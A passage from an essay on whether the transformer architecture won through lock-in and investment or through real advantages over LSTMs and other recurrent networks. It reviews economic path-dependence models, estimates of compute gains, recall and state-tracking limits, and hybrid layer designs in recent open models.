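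Merity's point about engineering is harder to dismiss. He suspected that a different LSTM variant would have worked better, but nobody had written a fast version, and he estimated that writing one would take as much effort as a whole paper. NVIDIA had not added a new LSTM variant to its standard library in a long time. Anyone who wanted to test a rival to the transformer had to overcome the lack of tools as well as the prevailing opinion.

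### How a small lead can become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models users who choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version in which each user would initially get a value of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Each adoption of a technology then adds 0.1 to its value for the next user.

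Suppose 30 users have chosen A and 15 have chosen B. To someone who prefers B, A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11 and B is worth 10 + 1.5 = 11.5, so this person still chooses B. If the next ten users all happen to choose A, the count becomes 40 to 15. A is then worth 12 to the person who prefers B, while B is still worth 11.5, so even this person chooses A. Every later user also chooses A, and its lead keeps growing.

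This is called lock-in, and it happens as soon as either technology is more than 20 users ahead, because 20 adoptions at 0.1 each cancel the initial difference of 2. Until then, each new user is equally likely to choose either technology. An early lead of 10 users gives A about a three in four chance of taking the whole market, even though neither technology is better overall.

A worse technology can also win. In another of Arthur's examples, all users have the same preferences, and B starts out worse than A but improves three times as fast:

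| Earlier adoptions | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

In an example from Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the first user chooses technology A, which makes A even more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. The first hundred users get a total payoff of 1,495, but would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B. Arthur adds that expectations about what other people will choose can make lock-in worse.

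Arthur therefore warned against assuming that a winning technology must have been the better one. Petrol cars overtook steam cars in North America in the late 1890s because one or two designs were temporarily superior. He cited a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that someone who can see B's potential has a reason to act on it. In the table's example, the first 30 users would lose 93 in total by choosing B, and the next 70 would gain 483. B's supplier could therefore pay the early users to adopt it and charge the later ones more. Puffert replies that people usually can't know the later values in advance.

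Both arguments apply to AI. A large company can bear the early losses and test an architecture on small models before committing to it. That makes lock-in to a much worse architecture less likely than lock-in to a bad typewriter keyboard, which thousands of typists and offices would have to abandon together. But small tests don't always predict how a network will behave at a thousand times the size. And if the company publishes its results, competitors get much of the benefit without sharing the cost.

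### What has gathered around attention

The investments made around the transformer favour attention to different degrees. Kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a chip, are the most specific, since a fast attention kernel doesn't speed up an LSTM. Danieli and colleagues had to write their own kernels for recurrent networks as late as 2025. They also released a software library that needs only the formula for a network's update and arranges the parallel training itself, so the next team to try a new recurrent network will have less work.

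Trained staff are a similar investment. In the economic historian Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, which Puffert summarises, typing schools taught touch-typing on QWERTY first. Employers bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists for them, which gave more people a reason to learn the layout. A company full of engineers who know how to train transformers has a similar reason to keep building them. However, Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most 2% to 6% more efficient, too little to repay the cost of retraining. This kind of lock-in can therefore keep out a slightly better architecture, but not necessarily a much better one. Much of what the engineers know, such as how to prepare data or run thousands of chips together, would also be useful for other networks.

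Chips are the most expensive investment, but the transformer influenced them less than people sometimes suppose. Parallel arithmetic and Google's TPUs both came before it. BINUS University's *Nvidia's Next GPU Shows That Transformers Are Transforming AI* (2022) describes a clear case in which the transformer did influence chip design, the "transformer engine" in NVIDIA's Hopper chips. The engine combines software with circuits that can multiply matrices of floating-point numbers (the usual computer format for numbers with fractions) as short as 8 bits, down from a minimum of 16 in the previous generation. But short numbers can speed up any network that consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, including many recurrent ones, so the engine is less specific to transformers than its name suggests. It also arrived five years after the transformer, so it can't explain the transformer's early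 lead, though it may help explain why that lead lasted.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for coming hardware before it is widely available, which would also create a market for new kinds of chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion. Diffusion is a poor example, because the diffusion language models from Nie and colleagues and from Google are transformers and work on many tokens at once, which suits the same chips. Such chips could do more to hold back networks that need unusual operations, such as capsule networks. Companies have also replaced most of the attention layers in some of their models with linear attention, despite the accumulated investment.

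### Whether research has become too narrow

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, thinks its success has become an obstacle to finding something better. VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* reports on an October 2025 talk in which he said that more money and talent had somehow made research narrower. Investors want returns, and researchers assume that three or four other groups are working on the same idea, so they rush their papers and choose safe projects. The transformer team had time to follow an idea that came up over lunch, and faced no pressure from management. "If the current technology was worse, more people would be looking for better," he said. He calls this problem "success capture", according to a podcast description on VoiceRank.

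Jones compared the situation to the years before 2017, when researchers worked hard on small improvements to recurrent networks that the transformer soon made irrelevant. He fears researchers are now doing the same with transformers while a breakthrough is near.

He has a commercial interest in this view, since he co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that looks for alternatives to the transformer. But in an interview with the Japanese bank MUFG, he said he had not become "anti-Transformer" and pointed to major advances in coding agents.

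If most researchers work on one architecture, the lack of a clearly better one is weaker evidence that none exists. Researchers may therefore have neglected good rivals, though this argument doesn't identify any. Jones's comparison with recurrent networks is more encouraging than he suggests. Researchers' focus on LSTMs in 2016 didn't prevent a small team from inventing the transformer, and the field abandoned LSTMs within a few years despite its investment in them. Companies have invested far more in transformers since then, so a successor would probably have to beat the transformer by more than the transformer beat the LSTM.

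## How far recurrent networks fell behind, and whether the gap could be closed

Published estimates of the transformer's advantage over older networks such as the LSTM range from about 3 times to 77 times. This advantage is usually measured as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the older network would need to match the transformer's results. If an LSTM needs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to predict text as well as a transformer trained with 10¹⁷, the gain at that level is 10. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the gain as a single number, when it depends on model size, text length and the versions of the two networks.

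### Early and late tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs with transformers trained on the same web pages, about 23 billion tokens in all, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a sequence as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

This fits the LSTM's fixed-size memory, which is a small handicap after 20 tokens and a serious one after 1,000. The result also means tests on short passages make LSTMs look better than tests on long documents would. Kaplan and colleagues compared models by size and did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

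### Estimating the gain from published results

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects the scores of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. It fits a formula that predicts a model's loss (the average of −ln p from pretraining) from its size, the amount of training data and its publication date. It then adds a term for the transformer, which lowers the loss by a fixed percentage.

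With 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent, the best value was 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that another architecture would need about 7.2 times the compute to make up the difference. The 95% confidence interval for that factor is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7. By the same method, Ho and colleagues estimated that improvements of all kinds halved the compute needed for a given loss every 8.4 months. A factor of 7.2 is 2.85 halvings, so the transformer was worth roughly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

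The formula assumes a fixed percentage, so the gain it gives grows little with scale, from 6.6 times at 10²² operations to 7.2 times at 10²⁵. Transformers are also newer than most of the recurrent models in the data, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of the architecture from other improvements over the same years. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, and they acknowledge that longer contexts might show a larger gain.

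### Training both kinds

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran the experiment directly. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) separately for each kind. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. They put the unavoidable part at 1.9 and subtracted it. The rest, ℓ, fell with training compute C according to a power law:

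ℓ = A × C^(−α)

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The exponent α sets how much a network benefits from extra compute. Ten times as much lowers ℓ by 19% for the modern transformer and by 14% for the LSTM, so the gap widens as the budget grows. At ℓ = 3.4 the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute, and at ℓ = 2.5 it needed 29 times. The second figure can be checked by solving the formula for C:

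Transformer: (86.2 / 2.5)^(1/0.093) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

LSTM: (39.7 / 2.5)^(1/0.067) ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

The ratio is about 25, and rounding in the published coefficients is enough to explain the difference from 29.

Most of the lead seems to come from the 2017 design rather than later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues built a 2017-style transformer by undoing four of these refinements, including changes to the position codes and the placement of normalisation. By the fitted lines, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern transformer. The split is uncertain, though. When they compared individual training runs instead, the LSTM needed 5.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer and the 2017-style transformer needed 2.7 times as much, so the LSTM needed only about 2.2 times as much as the older transformer at that loss.

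The set-up may have both helped and hurt the LSTM. Its texts were only 128 tokens long, which should have helped, given what Kaplan and colleagues found about early tokens. But the backward calculation that adjusts its weights stopped after 32 tokens, so it had less opportunity to learn longer-range connections. It also had only one layer, though Gundlach and colleagues tried two and got worse results at every size. They found little published work on scaling LSTMs and concede that better settings might narrow the gap.

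### Why the figures differ

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, but they did not train any models that large. Their fitted lines reach that gain when the LSTM uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Their biggest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷, some 500 times less, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Even the 29-fold figure probably depends on extending the LSTM's line by a factor of about eight.

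Extrapolating this far makes the result very sensitive to the exponents. The same method gives a total gain of 3,360 times for all algorithmic progress up to 2023, the largest part of which is the switch from LSTMs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with both lines' values fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, where there are measurements.

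To support the figure of 77, Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of 60 times to the transformer, but Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2 times. The 60 probably comes from an older result that Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. That comparison includes three years of other improvements in translation, so it overstates the transformer's contribution.

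The remaining estimates are compatible. Both 7.9 and 29 lie inside Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, and an average over models of many sizes could easily be near 7 even if the true gain rose from a few times for small models to dozens of times for large ones. I trust the trained comparison more for the direction of the trend, because it holds the data and the date constant, but I put little weight on any exact figure above 29.

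### From compute to years

If developers can buy more compute each year, a network that needs more of it reaches the same result later. The delay is the time that compute takes to grow by the amount of the gain:

years of delay = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth in training compute)

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a 29-fold gain equals about 2.2 years of growth (ln 29 / ln 4.5).

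| Estimate | Gain | Delay at 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 3.3 | 0.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, median | 7.2 | 1.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, ℓ = 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, ℓ = 2.5 | 29 | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 45.7 | 2.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 77 | 2.9 years |

The delay depends less on how fast compute grows than on the size of the gain. If compute grows 4.1 times a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the delay for a 29-fold gain rises only to 2.4 years. The median from Ho and colleagues gives 1.3 years here rather than two, because compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved.

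These delays are rough estimates because the formula treats the gain as fixed, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply that an LSTM would keep falling further behind. The LSTM would need 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.4, years of compute growth to match the improvement a transformer gets from one year. Seven years of progress with LSTMs would therefore bring about as much improvement as five with transformers, and this lag would add to whatever gap existed at the start.

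Counting operations also leaves out the time that chips spend idle while training an LSTM. If a chip completed useful operations at a third of the rate it does with a transformer, a 29-fold gain in operations would become an 87-fold gain in chip time, and the delay would rise from 2.2 to 3.0 years.

The calculation also assumes that companies would have kept increasing their budgets at the same rate. They did so after seeing what large transformers could do. Gwern argued that disappointing recurrent models would have stopped the spending. If so, the delay could have been much longer than any figure in the table. The delay could also have been shorter if someone had fixed the LSTM's flaws.

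### Repairing the LSTM

Feng and colleagues removed the previous output from the inputs to the LSTM's gates, so a gate in the first layer depends only on the current token and treats "bank" the same way after "river" as after "savings". Extra layers largely make up for this, because the second layer receives the first layer's output, which carries some context. On a task that requires copying certain tokens and ignoring the rest, their simplified LSTM scored 37.6% with one layer, 85.7% with two and 96.0% with three.

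"Were RNNs All We Needed?" tested language modelling only by having models predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The simplified LSTM and the transformer reached nearly the same loss, 1.555 and 1.547, but the transformer took 2,000 training steps and the LSTM took 625. Shakespeare's works are tiny by the standards of language-model training data, and the transformer eventually began to memorise them, so the test can't show how the two would compare on web-scale text.

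Apple's ParaRNN project is a much stronger test. Danieli and colleagues kept the gates' dependence on the previous state and used Newton's method to train in parallel anyway. They trained their adapted LSTM and a transformer at four sizes, on the same text and with the same number of tokens at each size, from 10.5 billion for the smallest models to 138 billion for the largest. Lower perplexity is better:

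| Approximate parameters | LSTM perplexity | Transformer perplexity | LSTM time per step | Transformer time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 18.40 | 17.00 | 116 ms | 81 ms |
| 1 billion | 13.11 | 12.90 | 235 ms | 157 ms |
| 2.9 billion | 10.87 | 10.97 | 400 ms | 267 ms |
| 7 billion | 9.16 | 9.55 | 715 ms | 520 ms |

The LSTM started behind but finished ahead, the opposite of the trend Gundlach and colleagues measured. Each training step still took 38% to 50% longer, but this slowdown is small compared with that of an ordinary LSTM.

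This result doesn't establish that the LSTM was better than the transformer. Danieli and colleagues tried only three learning rates for each model, and they note that the recurrent models trained more smoothly than the baselines at 7 billion parameters, so a better-tuned transformer might have kept its lead. Similar perplexity also did not guarantee similar abilities. At 2.9 billion parameters, the LSTM scored 24% on a set of hard school science questions, about what guessing would give, while the transformer scored 31%. At 7 billion, the LSTM scored 37% and the transformer 34%. The texts were 2,048 tokens long, so the results don't show how well the LSTM would handle long documents.

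The largest comparison comes from the group of Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) analysed 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. Their xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer given the same compute, throughout a more than 10,000-fold range of compute. It kept improving at a steady rate even when they trained small models on far more text than usual for their size.

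The xLSTM's advantage came mainly from needing less compute than a transformer of the same size. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers of equal size had about the same loss. But the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text length, so at 8,192 tokens, the length in most of the runs, an xLSTM could be larger than a transformer on the same budget. With shorter texts, the advantage should shrink.

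Beck and colleagues measured only loss, not task performance. Their training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, and several of them work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, so the transformer may not have been tuned as carefully. The xLSTM in this comparison also differs considerably from the 1997 LSTM. It uses only the variant whose gates ignore the previous output. Feng and colleagues describe that variant as storing its memory in a matrix and retrieving from it with a query vector, which makes it a close relative of linear attention.

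### What a team in 2017 could have built

Gundlach and colleagues tested a single LSTM layer of the kind researchers used before the transformer. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a modern transformer of 24 to 32 layers with an LSTM. The different trends suggest that much of the old LSTM's weakness came from the network around it and how people trained it, rather than from recurrence itself. The two experiments also differ in text length, model size and the details of the LSTM, so comparing them can't show how much each part mattered.

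Some of the ingredients were available in 2017 or soon after, and others were not:

| Ingredient of the revived networks | Available from |
|---|---|
| Parallel algorithm for linear recurrences | 1990 |
| Gates that ignore the previous output | 2017–2018 |
| LSTM in which each memory entry depends only on its own past value | 2018 |
| Alternating layers that mix positions with layers that process each one separately | 2017, in the transformer |
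| Rule for balancing model size against training data | 2022 |
| Newton's method for training neural networks in parallel | 2023 |
| Mamba's short convolution and gated normalisation | 2023 |

The simplest fix needed almost nothing new. In 2018 Martin and Cundy published a recurrent network called GILR that trained with the 1990 algorithm. Feng and colleagues say their simplified version of the gated recurrent unit, a slimmer relative of the LSTM, is GILR without one nonlinear function. So within about a year of the transformer paper, a team could have had a recurrent network that trained in parallel.

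Apple's version would have been harder to reach. To keep Newton's method practical, Danieli and colleagues cut the connections between entries of the LSTM's memory. This turns one LSTM with thousands of entries into thousands of tiny LSTMs, whose results the layers in between have to combine. A 2018 paper had already simplified an LSTM in a similar way to speed up step-by-step processing, but Danieli and colleagues took the idea of training such a network in parallel from work published in 2023 and later. They also limited the size of the recurrent weights, much as Mamba does, to stop the memory from overflowing on long texts.

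The missing training recipes might not have mattered much. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, removing four later refinements made the transformer only slightly worse. They estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the 2022 rule for balancing model size and training data was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, which is less than a year of growth at the rate used above. However, recurrent networks could depend more on such refinements than transformers do, and none of these studies trained a large recurrent network with only the methods of 2018.

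The arrangement of layers is harder to do without. Apple's LSTM and the xLSTM both arrange their layers like a transformer's, alternating recurrent layers with feed-forward ones. The components existed before 2017, including the shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable, so a team working on recurrent networks could have found a similar arrangement. But the team would have had to try it at a scale that nobody had yet shown to be worthwhile, without a large transformer to copy.

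## What attention can compute that a fixed-size memory cannot

The best of the repaired recurrent networks predicted text about as well as transformers, but an average over a whole text can hide a weakness at one kind of task. A network with a fixed-size memory is most likely to be weak at going back to an arbitrary earlier point in the text. The transformer's success looks more accidental if few tasks depend on that ability. If important tasks do, the developers of any rival would probably have had to add attention or an equivalent.

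### Why a fixed state cannot copy everything

Repeating a text word for word is the simplest task of this kind, and Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit on it by counting. A state of b bits can take 2^b different values. Once a network has read the text, everything it writes depends on the state, so it can produce at most 2^b different copies. But an alphabet of D symbols allows D^L strings of length L. If all of them are equally likely, the share that the network copies correctly is at most

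2^b / D^L

A random string of 300 letters contains 300 × log₂ 26, or about 1,410 bits. A network with a state of 1,000 bits can therefore copy at most one in 2^410 such strings. A better update rule doesn't change this limit, and neither do extra parameters, because the parameters are the same for every string. The limit applies to LSTMs, Mamba and linear attention.

A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string by taking the last n symbols it wrote, finding them in the original and writing the symbol that came next there. This goes wrong only if some run of n symbols occurs twice. In a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of size D, the probability of that is below L²/Dⁿ, which is less than 0.8% for 300 letters and n = 5. The transformer they trained seemed to use much the same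 method. Repeated runs of up to four letters barely affected its accuracy, but longer ones reduced it.

### Copying and lookup in practice

A state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers can store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so recurrent networks could in principle copy fairly long passages. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether they learn to do so. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest LSTM they managed to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model, and the LSTM never learned the task. After training only on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed on strings just slightly longer, while a transformer with a position code designed for the matching involved in copying stayed nearly perfect up to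 1,000 letters.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested published models trained on the same large body of text. They gave each model an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models were generally slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text.

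The recurrent networks did much better in another test, where the models received the search key before the text. They matched the best transformer, even on texts longer than those in training, because they could ignore everything until the key appeared in the text. They have difficulty when they must decide what to keep before they receive the question. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple remedy, supplying the text twice, improved recall.

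In ordinary text, exact recall matters for only a small share of tokens. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) isolates tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text, 1.7% of the total. On these tokens, four fixed-state models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax attention. This adds only 0.002 to 0.004 to the average loss over all tokens, so it would barely show in an overall comparison. When the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens back and the preceding token was the same, the difference grew to between 0.52 and 0.85. The fixed-state models then typically gave the correct token about half the probability that softmax attention did.

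### The price of keeping everything

A transformer pays for exact recall in memory. Consider a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, whose keys and values have 128 entries of 2 bytes each. For every token it stores

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The first 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up 13.1 gigabytes, in addition to the model's weights.

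Each recurrent Gated DeltaNet layer in *Olmo Hybrid* holds 30 × 96 × 192 numbers, or about 1.1 megabytes. Thirty-two layers would need 35 megabytes, whatever the length of the text. The transformer uses more memory than that after about 270 tokens, and 370 times as much at 100,000. Attention limited to a fixed number of recent tokens also uses a constant amount of memory, and *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) groups it with state-space models for that reason. Such attention can't retrieve anything that has dropped out of its window.

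Yet by the counting argument, 35 megabytes is enough to store about 18 million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the larger Mamba models also had enough bits for the passages they failed to copy. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports that Gated DeltaNet still fails to recall repeated pairs of tokens over long distances, although a small state would be enough in principle. Current recurrent networks start failing at recall long before they reach the counting limit, because of how they store information.

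### Attention without the softmax

The storage problem is easiest to see in linear attention. Schlag and colleagues derive it by removing the softmax, so that the output at position t becomes a plain sum of values weighted by their scores:

y_t = Σ_j (k_j · q_t) v_j

The query is the same in every term of the sum, so it can move outside:

y_t = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q_t = W_t q_t

The matrix W_t contains no queries. The network can build it up as it reads, by adding one grid of products for each token, and then discard the keys and values:

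W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

That is a recurrent network with W as its state. This rearrangement fails with the softmax, because the exponential of k_j · q_t doesn't separate into one factor for the key and another for the query.

In the earlier example, "Mary", "said" and "she" had keys (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). Adding the three grids gives a matrix with rows (25, 5) and (5, 15). Multiplying it by the query for "she", (2, 0), gives (50, 10). Dividing by the sum of the scores, 6, gives about (8.3, 1.7). Softmax attention gave (8.6, 1.4).

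The two results are close, but only softmax can concentrate on a single token. If the query is ten times as large, softmax puts practically all its weight on "Mary" and returns that token's value almost exactly. Linear attention still returns (8.3, 1.7), because all the scores grow by the same factor and the division cancels it. This result includes some of the value for "she" because the keys for "she" and "Mary" overlap. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a d-dimensional space can hold only d such keys, so a head whose keys have 96 entries can store at most 96 associations without interference.

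Schlag and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the network correct its memory. Before storing a new value, it looks up what W already returns for that key and writes only a fraction β of the difference:

W_t = W_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

This is DeltaNet's rule for overwriting old entries. It doesn't raise the limit of d.

The state-space models arrive at nearly the same formula. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplify Mamba's update so that a single number a_t between 0 and 1 shrinks the whole state at each step. The layer's output for an entire text is then

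Y = (L ⊙ QKᵀ)V

Each entry of L is the product of the shrinking factors between two positions, or zero for later tokens. If every factor is 0.9, a token ten places back keeps 35% of its influence. Apart from L, the layer differs from ordinary attention only in having no softmax. Developers can compute the layer either as a recurrence or as a large matrix multiplication, whichever is faster.

### Recurrent networks that learned attention

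If linear attention can be written as a recurrent network, training a recurrent network might produce attention without anyone designing it. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) trained a linear recurrent network with 100 neurons and multiplicative gates to imitate a small linear attention layer with inputs of four numbers. They could then remove 86 of the neurons without changing the output. Of the remaining 14, ten accumulated products of keys and values without decay, and four held only the current query. They calculated that a network of this kind needs at least 14 neurons to reproduce the layer.

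A second experiment is better evidence because its recurrent network had no attention layer to copy. The network was given 12 examples of an unfamiliar linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. Earlier work had shown that a linear attention layer solves this with one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a rule to data. The recurrent network learned the same calculation, and its loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best possible single step.

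These results suggest that training can find attention in a different kind of network. But they come from toy problems and involve only linear attention, which has limited recall. The recurrent version also needs far more parameters. For vectors of 100 entries, it needs on the order of 100 million, while a linear attention layer needs 30,000. An LSTM could in theory implement linear attention too, but training didn't find that solution. The gated recurrent unit, which can't implement attention, did best on the prediction task, so the task can be solved without attention.

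### Keeping track of a changing state

Attention has a weakness of its own in tracking a long series of changes. Suppose the task is to find a ball hidden under one of five cups after a text describes many swaps. A recurrent network can keep the current arrangement in its state and update it after every swap, but a transformer has to find the answer in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are.

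Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Mamba and its predecessor S4 have the same limitation as transformers, even though state-space models look suited to this task. Both kinds of model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can handle. Tracking five objects through a series of swaps is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, so neither kind of model can solve it if the two classes differ, as most theorists believe. Mamba's limitation has a fairly intuitive explanation. Its update multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number, which gives the same result in any order, so it can't capture the order of the swaps.

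When Merrill and colleagues trained networks on a version of the task, a one-layer simple recurrent network learned it at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and the transformers needed at least as many as the other two. LSTMs belong with the simple recurrent network because their update is also nonlinear in the state. Jelassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which LSTMs easily tracked a changing variable in unfamiliar sequences while transformers failed.

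The gap between LSTMs and the newer recurrent networks has since narrowed, thanks to a very small change. DeltaNet's rule multiplies the old state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, this turns the pair (3, 7) into (5, 5), which loses the information about which number was where. Doubling β turns (3, 7) into (7, 3), which is a swap. *Olmo Hybrid* tests the change with short programs that swap five variables, look up one bit in a list, or use a swapped variable to decide which bit to look up:

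| Network | Following 128 swaps | Finding one of 128 bits | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | falls steeply | near-perfect | falls |
| Gated DeltaNet | 22% | 67% | weak |
| Gated DeltaNet, β doubled | near-perfect | 68% | falls |
| Hybrid | 36% | perfect | 57% |
| Hybrid, β doubled | near-perfect | perfect | near-perfect |

Guessing would get 20% of the swap questions and 50% of the others right. The doubling removed the weakness on swaps but barely improved recall.

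A network that can represent a solution won't necessarily learn it in training. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) describes a family of state-space models that can in theory track rearrangements of three objects but often fail to learn a method that works on longer sequences. A proof that a network can't represent a solution is more conclusive, because it means no amount of data could teach the network that solution. According to *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026), a state-space model with Mamba's type of update and fixed numerical precision can't recognise whether a string of a's has even length.

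### How much attention is enough

A transformer can get around its difficulty with swaps by writing down the arrangement after each one, because every token it writes gives it another pass through its layers. This also lets people read the steps. A recurrent network, however much it writes, can't recover information its state has lost. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, imagine one person running such a network on the first part of a text and passing only the final state to another, who runs it on the rest. For the second person to be able to answer any question about the first part, the state would have to contain all of it.

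A recurrent network's limited memory also prevents it from solving some problems that don't look like lookup. Wen and colleagues consider the problem of deciding, from a list of connections between n points, whether exactly one path joins each pair of points. A transformer of fixed size can solve this by writing out a tour of the points, but a recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than n can't, however much reasoning it writes out.

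Their experiment with ordinary questions shows a similar pattern. They used models with about 1.3 billion parameters and 350 questions that all the models could answer from two relevant paragraphs. When they mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs, the Mamba model got worse faster than the transformer. A hybrid with only four attention layers did much better than Mamba. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, all the models held steady, so the extra length wasn't the problem.

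Wen and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with just one attention layer on top can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided it can write out its reasoning. In the 32-layer example, one attention layer would need 410 megabytes for 100,000 tokens, compared with 13.1 gigabytes for all 32. A recurrent network without attention gains the same power if it can run text searches on its own input, although Wen and colleagues note that no training data exists for this.

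Trained hybrids seem to rely on attention for lookup too. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which hybrids read a passage and then continued with only their stored keys and values or only their recurrent state. The models could not retrieve particular items from the recurrent state.

Some form of lookup therefore looks hard to avoid in any model that has to answer unexpected questions about long texts. Researchers would not have needed the 2017 transformer paper to discover it, since recurrent translation models already used attention. But recall doesn't require removing recurrence, as the transformer did, and removing it makes a changing state harder to track.

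## What developers build now that alternatives exist

If attention survives mainly because of the investment around it, a well-funded developer who seriously tries to replace it should succeed. Several companies have tried since 2023. Those that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also tend to publish reports describing the layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the layer designs of their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from Chinese companies.

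### Attention in current open models

Ordinary (full) attention takes a great deal of computation when a text runs to a million tokens. Developers reduce this mainly by replacing some attention layers with recurrent ones or by using sparse attention, in which the model still keeps a record of the whole text but each position attends to only a small selection of it.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Full attention | Sparse or compressed attention |
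|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 (January 2025) | 7 in 8 | 1 in 8 | none |
| MiniMax-M2 (October 2025) | none | all | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | none | none | all 61 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 of 93 | 24 of 93 | none |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) | 3 in 4 | none | 1 in 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 34 of 45 | none | 11 of 45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 of 93 | none | 24 of 93 |

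The figures for MiniMax-01, Qwen and GLM come from Leiphone's *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, a history of these designs in a Chinese technology publication.

**Kimi K3**, from the company Moonshot AI, uses full attention in 26% of its layers. The recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. In the notation used earlier for DeltaNet, the update in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) is

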